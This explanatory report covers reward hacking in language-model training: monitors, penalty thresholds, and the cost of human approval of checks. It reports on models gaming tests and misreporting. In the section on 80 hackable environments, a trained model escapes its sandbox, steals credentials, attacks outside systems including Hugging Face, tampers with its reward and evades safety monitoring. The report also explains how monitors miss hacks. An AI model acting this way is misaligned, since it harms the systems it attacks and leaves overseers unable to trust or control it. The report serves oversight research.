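The researchers built a simulator that tracks, for each task, how likely the model is to solve it, cheat or fail. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict when cheating would begin in the larger one under eight training plans. Its typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. They then used it to choose task orders, which delayed the start of cheating by 97% on average compared with four simpler orders, but did not prevent it. The simulator is useful for a known loophole, but it can't predict cheating through one nobody has discovered, because it needs earlier runs in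 which the model cheated and a detector that recognised it.

Some models hardly learn to cheat. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. The models learned the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless they were instructed to look for some. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that weak tests had missed.

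The tendency also differs between model families. EleutherAI trained four models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When nobody asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, still used the 13 new exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two experiments in which no cheating appeared, and attributes this to the exploitable behaviour being too rare for the model to find in the time available. Deng's team also used Qwen 3 models, so the contrast with EleutherAI's results probably has a lot to do with how easy the team's two loopholes were to find.

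So the growth model is a reason to keep watching, but a poor way to predict the date. Its most useful lesson is that either learning or cheating can raise the pass rate, so another measurement is needed to tell them apart.

### Qwen's monitor for coding agents

In June 2026 the Qwen Team described such a measurement in *The Verification Horizon*. The monitor covers everything an agent did during an attempt: the commands it ran, the files it opened and edited, its use of the network and the project's history, and the final repair.

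The team first counted suspicious behaviour in an internal Qwen model's attempts at its training tasks. The team had already removed later versions of the code from each project's history and switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | | 60.0% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
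| Reasoning about hidden tests or the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the program or settings that run the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Altering tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fetching the actual solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that closing the known leaks reduced the advantage of most shortcuts, but that fetching the solution still helped. The first conclusion is less certain than the second, because an agent probably tampers with tests most often when it is stuck. A pass rate of 47% could therefore still be far better than it would have managed honestly on the same tasks. In the growth model, whether a shortcut spreads depends on how it compares with honest work on those tasks.

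During training, the monitor compares each attempt with a list of patterns, such as opening the original repair on GitHub or searching for the identifier of the change that contains it. A match triggers a penalty. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads recent attempts, mainly those that passed or set off the monitor, and the team adds any new shortcut that keeps recurring to the list.

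The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three software benchmarks. A "hacked" success passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a "clean" success passes without triggering it. The averages were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked successes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All successes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The model that cheated looks almost 8 points better by the ordinary pass rate. On SWE-bench Verified, its hacked successes outnumbered its clean ones. Its clean success rate fell sharply late in training, while the ordinary pass rate could remain high.

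These effects are large, but the figures count only the shortcuts that the monitor detects. The same monitor was used to penalise cheating and to classify successes as clean, so a model that had learned to cheat in a way it misses would score as well as an honest one. Part of the rise in clean successes may also have little to do with skill. When an agent looks up a fix that it could have written itself, the success counts as hacked, so writing the fix instead would raise the clean count without any gain in ability.

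An independent measurement would help with the first problem. People could read a random sample of the clean successes, or the developer could run a second monitor that never affects the reward. Arunkumar and colleagues could see their model padding its explanations only because an exact oracle scored every attempt without influencing training.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar precautions for another coding model. Its developers test each repair in a separate environment, and a judge model examines every repair that passes. They also look for nearly identical repairs that received different verdicts, which reveals an unreliable check even when nobody knows which repairs are correct.

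### How large a penalty has to be

Beam's judge gives a detected hack a reward of zero, which is what an honest failure earns. The growth model shows when that is enough. Let the monitor catch a share $d$ of the attempts that use a shortcut, and let a caught attempt earn $-P$. The shortcut then earns $(1-d) - dP$ on average, and it stops spreading only if this is less than the honest pass rate $h$, which requires

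$$d > \frac{1-h}{1+P}$$

If caught cheating attempts earn zero reward ($P = 0$), cheating earns less than honest work on average only when the monitor catches enough of the attempts. It has to catch more than 70% when honest work passes 30% of the time, and more than 99% when honest work passes 1% of the time. If a caught attempt earns −1, these thresholds fall to 35% and about 50%. On hard tasks, withholding the reward without adding a penalty therefore works only if the monitor catches almost every attempt.

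In one experiment, *hacktrace* (2026) gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted a weight $\lambda$ times the monitor's suspicion score, which ranged from 0 to 1. When $\lambda$ is 1 or less, a cheat that the monitor detects can still earn more than an honest failure. After 120 steps with $\lambda = 1$, between 30% and 39% of the passing attempts were cheating, depending on the monitor. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the share was 53% for one monitor and 81% for the other. Stronger penalties did suppress the cheating.

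A penalty does not work on a hack that the monitor never detects. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a penalty stopped Qwen3-8B from using the one hack their monitor could detect. The model then used another hack, which they had deliberately hidden from the monitor, on about 26% of attempts.

Updating the list of patterns, as the Qwen Team does, partly solves the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses the same idea for creative writing and clinical counselling, where a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward. Adding penalties during training produced better responses than using that reward alone, while retraining the reward model on the new tricks did not stop the cheating. The method can add a penalty only after a trick appears in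 the model's responses, so it always lags somewhat behind new forms of cheating.

A developer can also use a monitor without making its output part of the reward. The model then has less to gain from deceiving the monitor, but people have to fix the environment or discard the affected training when the monitor finds cheating.

### Three days of training discarded

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had picked up the habit in environments whose instructions mentioned one. It had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats.

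The company went back to a version of the model from before it had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. Changing the environments is essential. In the growth model, going back without changing them only returns the shortcut to its earlier frequency, and the same reward difference makes it spread again.

Going back to an earlier point in training also depends on noticing the cheating early. Anthropic says it did not detect the tendency to cheat in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. By then, a developer has to choose between discarding most of the run and trying to train the habit away. The notes to the reviewer were easy to spot because they looked odd, but a model that quietly stored test answers would have been harder to notice.

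### A model trained on 80 hackable environments

To find out what happens when nobody intervenes, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Opus, its line of large models, on 80 real training environments with known faults. Monitoring had caught models cheating in some of them during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found the others hackable. The researchers then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios and compared it with the version they had started from.

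Some scenarios drew on real incidents from the summer of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. In the scenarios, another language model simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk.

The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked internal and outside systems to get an answer key. In one scenario, the model was told that it had access to the real internet and was not allowed to attack anything outside the exercise. It still attacked an outside company's systems, even after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. The model attacked Hugging Face anyway.

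In other tests, the trained model tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The starting version never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same simulations, and none of the public Claude models tested behaved as badly as the trained one.

This is good evidence that the additional training caused the change. It is weaker evidence that the cheating in that training was responsible, because the starting version had also had less reinforcement learning overall. Training another copy for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would show whether the cheating or the extra reinforcement learning caused the change. The experiment also used a much higher share of bad environments than ordinary training would. Judging by the share that Anthropic flagged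 during its April freeze, even a developer that filtered nothing would mix the bad environments with many sound ones.

The model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers also found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. The damage stayed within situations that resembled a graded test, which is partly reassuring but also means that the model could easily have passed an ordinary safety evaluation.

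OpenAI calls such behaviour reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Versions of several leading models have reasoned about their graders during training without special prompting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that reward-seeking increased during one production training run and was substantially stronger in models trained to cheat. This is a practical problem for developers because a reward-seeking model behaves best when it thinks it is being graded on good behaviour.

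### Giving a model permission to cheat

An earlier Anthropic experiment, published in November 2025, found damage beyond graded tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming.

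Both experiments show that rewarded cheating can lead to worse behaviour, but they differ in how far that behaviour spread. They used different starting models and different environments, and either could explain the difference. Golechha, Black and Bloom studied the question at the UK AI Security Institute, outside any company's production training. As its title indicates, their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports some of the same effect.

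The 2025 researchers also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that exploiting the reward is allowed. This greatly reduced the misaligned behaviour, while instructions that strictly prohibited cheating increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats against explicit instructions learns to disregard what people want, while one that cheats with permission learns only that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. Anthropic said it already used the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

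The permission probably has to be in the instructions themselves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. The model then trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and it still became misaligned.

Inoculation prompting improves the model's behaviour outside the training task, but it does not repair the check. The model still gets rewards for wrong work, so it learns less about doing the task properly.

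### Whether cheating passes to the next generation

If models write and review the checks for their successors, a fault in one generation's checks might lead to more faults in the next. A model trained on checks with a loophole could learn to exploit it. If its developer then has it write and approve checks for the next model, what it learned might make its checks contain more loopholes than those of a model with clean training, and its successor could learn to exploit them too.

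The third step could happen in several ways. The least sinister is that the model has learned to produce the shortcut as a normal solution. A model rewarded for deleting repeated words might write a reference solution that deletes them, and a check built around that solution would accept the fault. The model might also sabotage the check deliberately. Or it might write whatever check gets past the automatic filters with the least effort, because those filters act as another grader.

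A model could also learn to cheat from text it trains on. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary results in which training on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to cheat made a model cheat more or less often, depending on the documents. A model's writings about cheating could therefore influence a successor that trains on them, no matter who writes the checks.

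Measurements cover only parts of this chain. The closest evidence comes from the November 2025 experiment, in which researchers asked the cheating model to help write code for their safety study and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Such a tool is a kind of check, so a model that had learned to cheat did write a worse check. But the tool was meant to catch models like itself, so the model may have had a reason to weaken it that would not apply to tests for a sorting function. Nobody trained another model on the result, either. By contrast, the model in the experiment with the 80 environments showed no sign of sabotaging research.

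*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, warns that a model that judges its own answers can inflate its scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four simple games, one of which relied on self-evaluation. Neither paper shows that a model would score another model's attempts too generously when it gains nothing from doing so.

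None of these studies traced the weakness from one model, through the checks it wrote, to a second model trained with those checks. The claim is plausible, but so far it rests only on argument.

Whether the weakness would accumulate depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Let $w_n$ be the share of exploitable checks that generation $n$ writes, $a$ the share that a model with clean training would write anyway, and $b$ the strength of inheritance:

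$$w_{n+1} = a + b\,w_n$$

If $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 0.5, the share of exploitable checks rises from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and levels off at 10%. If $b$ is 1.5 instead, the share rises from 5% to 12.5%, 24% and 41%, and keeps rising until nearly every check is exploitable. If something outside the models, such as an exact oracle or a person with a reference solution, removes 80% of the exploitable checks before each round of training, the share stays below 1.5% in both cases. A reviewer from the same family of models might not catch that many, because it could miss the faults that the model that wrote the checks inherited.

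Nobody has measured $b$, but the experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could train one copy of a model on checks with a known loophole and another on repaired versions of the same checks, then have both write and review checks for new tasks. Running those new checks on labelled attempts, as Yin and colleagues did, would show whether the first copy's checks accept more wrong work. Training fresh models on each copy's checks, and scoring them separately with an exact oracle, would show whether the difference carries over to the next generation. The experiment would be worth running twice, once telling the two copies that someone will grade their checks and once not, because the model from the 80 environments misbehaved only when it had a grader to satisfy.

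## Deciding which checks may be used without a person's approval

Human approval is slow and imperfect, but so are the automatic alternatives. The two kinds of pipeline differ in what they cost and in the mistakes they tend to make:

| | A model writes the check and nobody approves it | A person approves each check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | Computing time only; rebuilding a website for about 50 tasks cost $3.60 | 30 minutes to 2 hours of work, or $25 to $100 at $50 an hour |
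| Typical error | Rejects correct work: the best model's checks failed about a third of correct attempts | Accepts wrong work: a strong model got false repairs past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks that engineers had revised |
| What it fails to see | Requirements missing from the instruction, and mistakes that the task and check share | Shortcuts that no reviewer thought of, and faults in the software that runs the tests |
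| Speed of repair | As fast as a program can rewrite and retest the check | Every repaired check goes back to a reviewer |
| Who is answerable | Whoever runs the pipeline, for all the checks at once | The person who approved the check |

The table suggests how to divide the work of reviewing checks. A program can run a reference solution to find checks that reject everything, and a strong model can search for shortcuts, but neither can determine what the person who set the task wanted. The table doesn't prove that one pipeline is more accurate, because the typical errors come from different kinds of task and programmers wrote most of the checks behind the right-hand column.

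### Training on approved and unapproved checks

To find out which pipeline trains the better model, someone would have to train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one using the model-written checks unchanged and the other using them after people had approved or repaired them. An oracle that influenced neither run would then score both copies. None of the training experiments in the earlier sections made this comparison.

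The closest evidence comes from two Qwen Team experiments in *The Verification Horizon*. In one, a model did better on two of three benchmarks after an AI reviewer removed training tasks with unsuitable tests. The other used long programming projects whose specifications leave most of the details open. An AI agent inspected the finished code and judged it against the specification. Training data selected by this agent gave consistently better results than the same amount of data chosen at random. Removing bad verdicts therefore helps, but no person approved the checks in either experiment. The selection also changed which tasks or solutions the model learned from, so better verdicts may explain only part of the gain.

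Absolute Zero's comparison of self-made and curated exercises has a similar limitation, because the tasks differed along with the checks.

A proper experiment would also need to measure cheating separately from benchmark scores. If human approval mainly removes shortcuts, the model trained on unapproved checks might score higher on the benchmark, as Qwen's unmonitored model did. The time reviewers would need is not a major obstacle, since approving 2,000 checks at half an hour each takes about 1,000 hours.

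### Oracles, changing checks and certification

The most permissive position with good evidence behind it is that a model may write its own check if an oracle computes the verdict. Ding and colleagues describe theorem proving as the purest case, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step without asking a model's opinion. But their survey also shows how rarely such an oracle is available for open-ended research. Of the 24 research systems they examined, nine ran the whole cycle from idea to result without a person. Only one of the nine had an outside source confirming its results during the cycle, and it predates language-model agents. (The classification is approximate, since a second reader often disagreed about how autonomous a system was.)

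Physical experiments don't always show whether a result is correct either, because someone still has to interpret the measurements correctly. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that no fixed check stays adequate as the model improves. A check should be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust against a model that tries to exploit it, but the paper finds that most methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Judge models are cheap and faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but too expensive to use on every task. The paper overstates the reliability of expert review, since the engineers who repaired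 SWE-Bench Pro left many checks that a strong model could fool.

The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, by which no single program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a verifier can still prove that a particular program is correct, as the Dafny verifier did. The better argument for changing checks is the observation that models in training find new shortcuts. An exact check for sums stays correct as a model gets better at arithmetic, although the model stops learning from it once it always passes.

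A third view is that people should certify environments before models train in them. Anthropic follows a version of this. It reports that environments that a model can cheat in, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Since the freeze in April, rewards and environments have had to meet an agreed specification. After its security incidents in the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. At the end of August, some were still waiting for manual review and others for a better automatic monitor. So even though Anthropic favours certification, it reserves its most careful human review for the environments where a mistake could do the most harm.

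### Appeals, confessions and random audits

AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks a better check moves the problem without solving it. In an essay written after the attack on Hugging Face, he argues that a cheating model has done exactly what training rewarded. Developers can't list every solution they would object to, so the reward always leaves something out. Training a second model to catch the cheating helps, but that model has no standard for deciding whether an ambiguous attempt was a cheat. The two models could even produce plausible tests, and solutions that pass them, while both overlooking part of the specification.

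He therefore borrows ideas from the legal system, including a right of appeal. In the Hugging Face incident, he writes, the agents had an impossible task because files they needed were missing, so only cheating could earn a reward. A right of appeal would let a model stop and report the missing files, with evidence that a separate verifier could easily confirm. Difficult appeals would go to more capable verifiers and finally to a person.

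To discourage frivolous appeals, the model also has to state the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed. It then pays a penalty called the Brier score,

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal has a 30% chance. Stating 30% costs 0.21 on average, while stating 90% costs 0.57, so exaggeration doesn't pay. Beren adds deliberately impossible tasks and randomly forced appeals, because otherwise a model could avoid the penalty by never appealing.

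Appeals can expose impossible tasks and false rejections, but a model has no reason to appeal when the check wrongly accepts its work. The essay proposes confessions for these cases. After each attempt, the model reports whether it cheated and earns a separate reward if the report is accurate. This reward must not affect what the model learns about doing the task, or the model might cheat to have something to confess. A verifier independently reports on the same attempt, and a stronger verifier investigates when the two reports disagree.

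When both reports show no problems, an auditor still examines a few attempts chosen at random. In a run of 59,000 attempts, auditing one in 200 would cover 295. If a shortcut appears in 1% of attempts, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one use of it, but the auditor still has to recognise it.

Beren calls his proposals speculative and reports no experiments with them. He concedes that the top verifier can also be wrong, and that all the parts may share a blind spot. His example also weakens the case for choosing institutions over better checks, because running a reference solution in the agents' environment would have revealed the missing files before any agent needed to appeal. Appeals make most sense for faults that the tests before training have missed.

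### What OpenAI asks of graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability makes models harder to analyse this rigorously.

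Some of OpenAI's guidelines concern checks, which it calls graders. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean their training datasets with AI agents and manual review, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide its intentions from the monitors that read it.

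Other guidelines cover who is responsible. Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, including data it generated and attempts it graded. A developer who discards a model could then find the checks it wrote for other models.

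Neither article mentions a maximum error rate for graders, a test on labelled attempts, or a rule against a model writing the checks for its own training. Neither says that a person must approve each check, and "manual review" could mean reading every check or only a few. As the articles describe them, the guidelines would leave the managers to decide whether the graders are accurate enough. They also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how people use the model afterwards.

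Even the clear rule that graders must not see a model's hidden reasoning has proved hard to follow. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which some graders saw the reasoning by mistake. Redwood, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning because of misconfigured software. A developer therefore needs an automatic test that the grader can't see the reasoning, because a manager's approval doesn't show that the software follows the rule.

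In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought full implementation would be a large improvement on current practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. These reviews evaluate models and their safeguards, so individual checks still need to be tested.

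### Testing seven conditions for leaving a person out

Each condition below is a plausible reason to use a check without individual approval. The middle column gives a case where that reason fails.

| Condition | What happens without it | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Something outside the model computes the verdict | Majority voting keeps rewarding the same wrong answer | Yes, for anyone to know that the check deserves trust |
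| The task's wording matches the check | A customer asks to return "one of my latest orders", but the check accepts only one of them | Yes |
| The attempt can't alter the check or what it reads | A fake program prints the screen resolutions that the check expects | Yes, but it needs rewording |
| Permitted variations pass and attacks fail | The sorting check rejects alphabetical order and rewards deleting repeated words | Yes |
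| Testing continues as the model improves | A newer model fools checks that withstood an older one | Yes, though an exact check needs less of it |
| The developer can roll training back | The model keeps a habit that it learned from a faulty check | No, but it limits the damage |
| A missed error would do little harm | An agent deletes customer records to free up space on a server | No, but it determines how much evidence to demand |

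Training can succeed without an outside verdict. In the Countdown experiment, training with one judge prompt produced as much improvement as training with an exact program. But three other prompts looked just as good early in training, and the researchers needed the exact program to find out which of the four kept working. Without an outside verdict, a developer can't tell whether a check is good.

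Taken literally, the ban on altering what the check reads would exclude every customer-service task that requires the agent to change the database. A workable version would let the agent affect what the check reads, but only through actions that the task permits. The developer can enforce this by replaying the agent's permitted actions on a fresh copy of the database and keeping the check somewhere the agent can't reach.

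Exact checks need repeated testing too, because the software around them can fail. Beren notes that even a win at Go depends on a computer that a capable enough player could attack. Monitors need repeated testing more than exact checks do. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor that is useful early in training may later miss the cheating altogether.

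The developer needs new attacks and more realistic environments as well as a record of the old ones, because rerunning old tests is not enough. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would elsewhere.

Rolling back restores only one model, even if someone notices the problem in time. Any checks that model has already written for another training run stay in use until somebody removes them. Hu and colleagues propose a way to undo some of the damage without rolling back. During training, they confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete at the end. In their experiments, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed, but they tested only small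 models and simple monitors.

The experiment with 80 hackable environments suggests that cheating learned in some tasks can lead to harmful actions in others. If so, a task's subject is not enough to judge the possible harm, and a coding exercise may not be safer than a task about bank accounts. A minor fault shared by thousands of exercises may be more dangerous than a serious fault in one task.

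A check can meet all seven conditions and still train a model to do something nobody wants, as with the sorting task whose author mistakenly asked for the longest words first. Meeting the conditions shows, at most, that a check follows the task as written. Even that isn't certain, because the tests cover only attacks that somebody has tried.

A person has to decide whether a kind of task is worth training on and whether its wording expresses its purpose. One decision can cover thousands of tasks if they share a check and a way of generating instructions. But if each task has its own check, approving the purpose does not show that the checks are right.

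### Three batches

Suppose a developer has to approve three batches of tasks. Reading a check takes half an hour, and repairing a difficult one takes two hours, as it did for the SWE-Bench Pro engineers. The other times and shares below are assumptions, which a developer should replace with its own measurements.

The largest batch has 50,000 tasks that ask a model to predict the output of a Python program. They all use the same check, which runs the program and compares the model's answer with the actual output. People should approve this check. Two engineers could each spend a day reviewing it and the software that runs it, for a total of 16 hours. They should then read 300 randomly chosen tasks, which would take another 25 hours at five minutes each. If they find no faults, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the tasks, or 500, are faulty.

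Running each exercise ten times instead of twice would also cut the share of coin-tossing programs that get through from half to 1 in 512.

The second batch has 5,000 software repairs, each with its own generated tests. A program first discards any test that rejects the correct repair or accepts the unrepaired code, and the developer generates replacements. Then a strong model tries to write incorrect repairs that pass the remaining tests, and a reviewing model compares the tests with the instruction. OpenAI's automatic filter flagged 39% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. At a similar rate, about 2,000 of the 5,000 repairs would need attention.

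Engineers should review these 2,000 flagged cases, which takes 333 hours at ten minutes each. If they drop 1,500 and repair 500, the repairs take another 1,000 hours. They should also read 300 of the 3,000 unflagged checks in full, which takes 150 hours. This sample will probably contain some faults, since the final pass over SWE-Bench Pro found many that the audits had missed. If it does, a program should search the whole batch for the same kind of fault. If the faults have little in common, the engineers should read the other 2,700 unflagged checks.

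Reading all 5,000 checks would take 2,500 hours, so this plan saves about 1,000 hours. More importantly, successful attacks give the engineers specific examples to judge, whereas people who only read a test often fail to see how a wrong solution could pass it. Dropping a task is also easier in training than in a benchmark, where it changes what the score measures. But the engineers should record what kinds of task they drop, so they can notice if the model is getting no practice at one of them.

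The last batch has 2,000 customer-service tasks, each with a model-written check on the final state of the database. People should approve all of these checks, which takes 1,000 hours. In Yin and colleagues' study, generated checks rejected most valid attempts at such tasks. The right outcome often depends on company rules that the instruction leaves out, so the reviewers need to know those rules. Before they start, an agent should carry out each task correctly so that a program can discard any check that rejects the correct result.

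Templates could shorten this review. Suppose the model has to fill in one of 40 approved templates, for returns, exchanges and so on, instead of writing a new check each time. Approving the templates takes 160 hours, at four hours each. Spending ten minutes comparing each instruction with its completed template takes another 333 hours, so the total falls to about 490.

Without these templates, the plan compares with full review as follows:

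| Batch | What people approve | Hours | Hours to review every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 output predictions | The shared template and a sample of 300 tasks | 41 | 25,000 |
| 5,000 software repairs | Flagged cases and a sample of 300 others | 1,483 | 2,500 |
| 2,000 customer-service tasks | Every check | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 2,524 | 28,500 |

Ten engineers could carry out the plan in a little over six weeks, while reviewing every task would take them well over a year.

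People have to repeat some of the work for each new model. In Rajan's tests, the share of tasks on which a false repair passed was 35 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 5.5 than for Claude Sonnet 4. With a similar increase, people would have to sort about 1,800 more flagged software repairs, which would take 300 hours, although some of those false repairs would turn out to be harmless. The output-prediction batch needs fewer hours of work but a stricter stopping rule. If a model finds a way to fool the shared check, all 50,000 tasks should be removed from training until a person has approved the repaired check.
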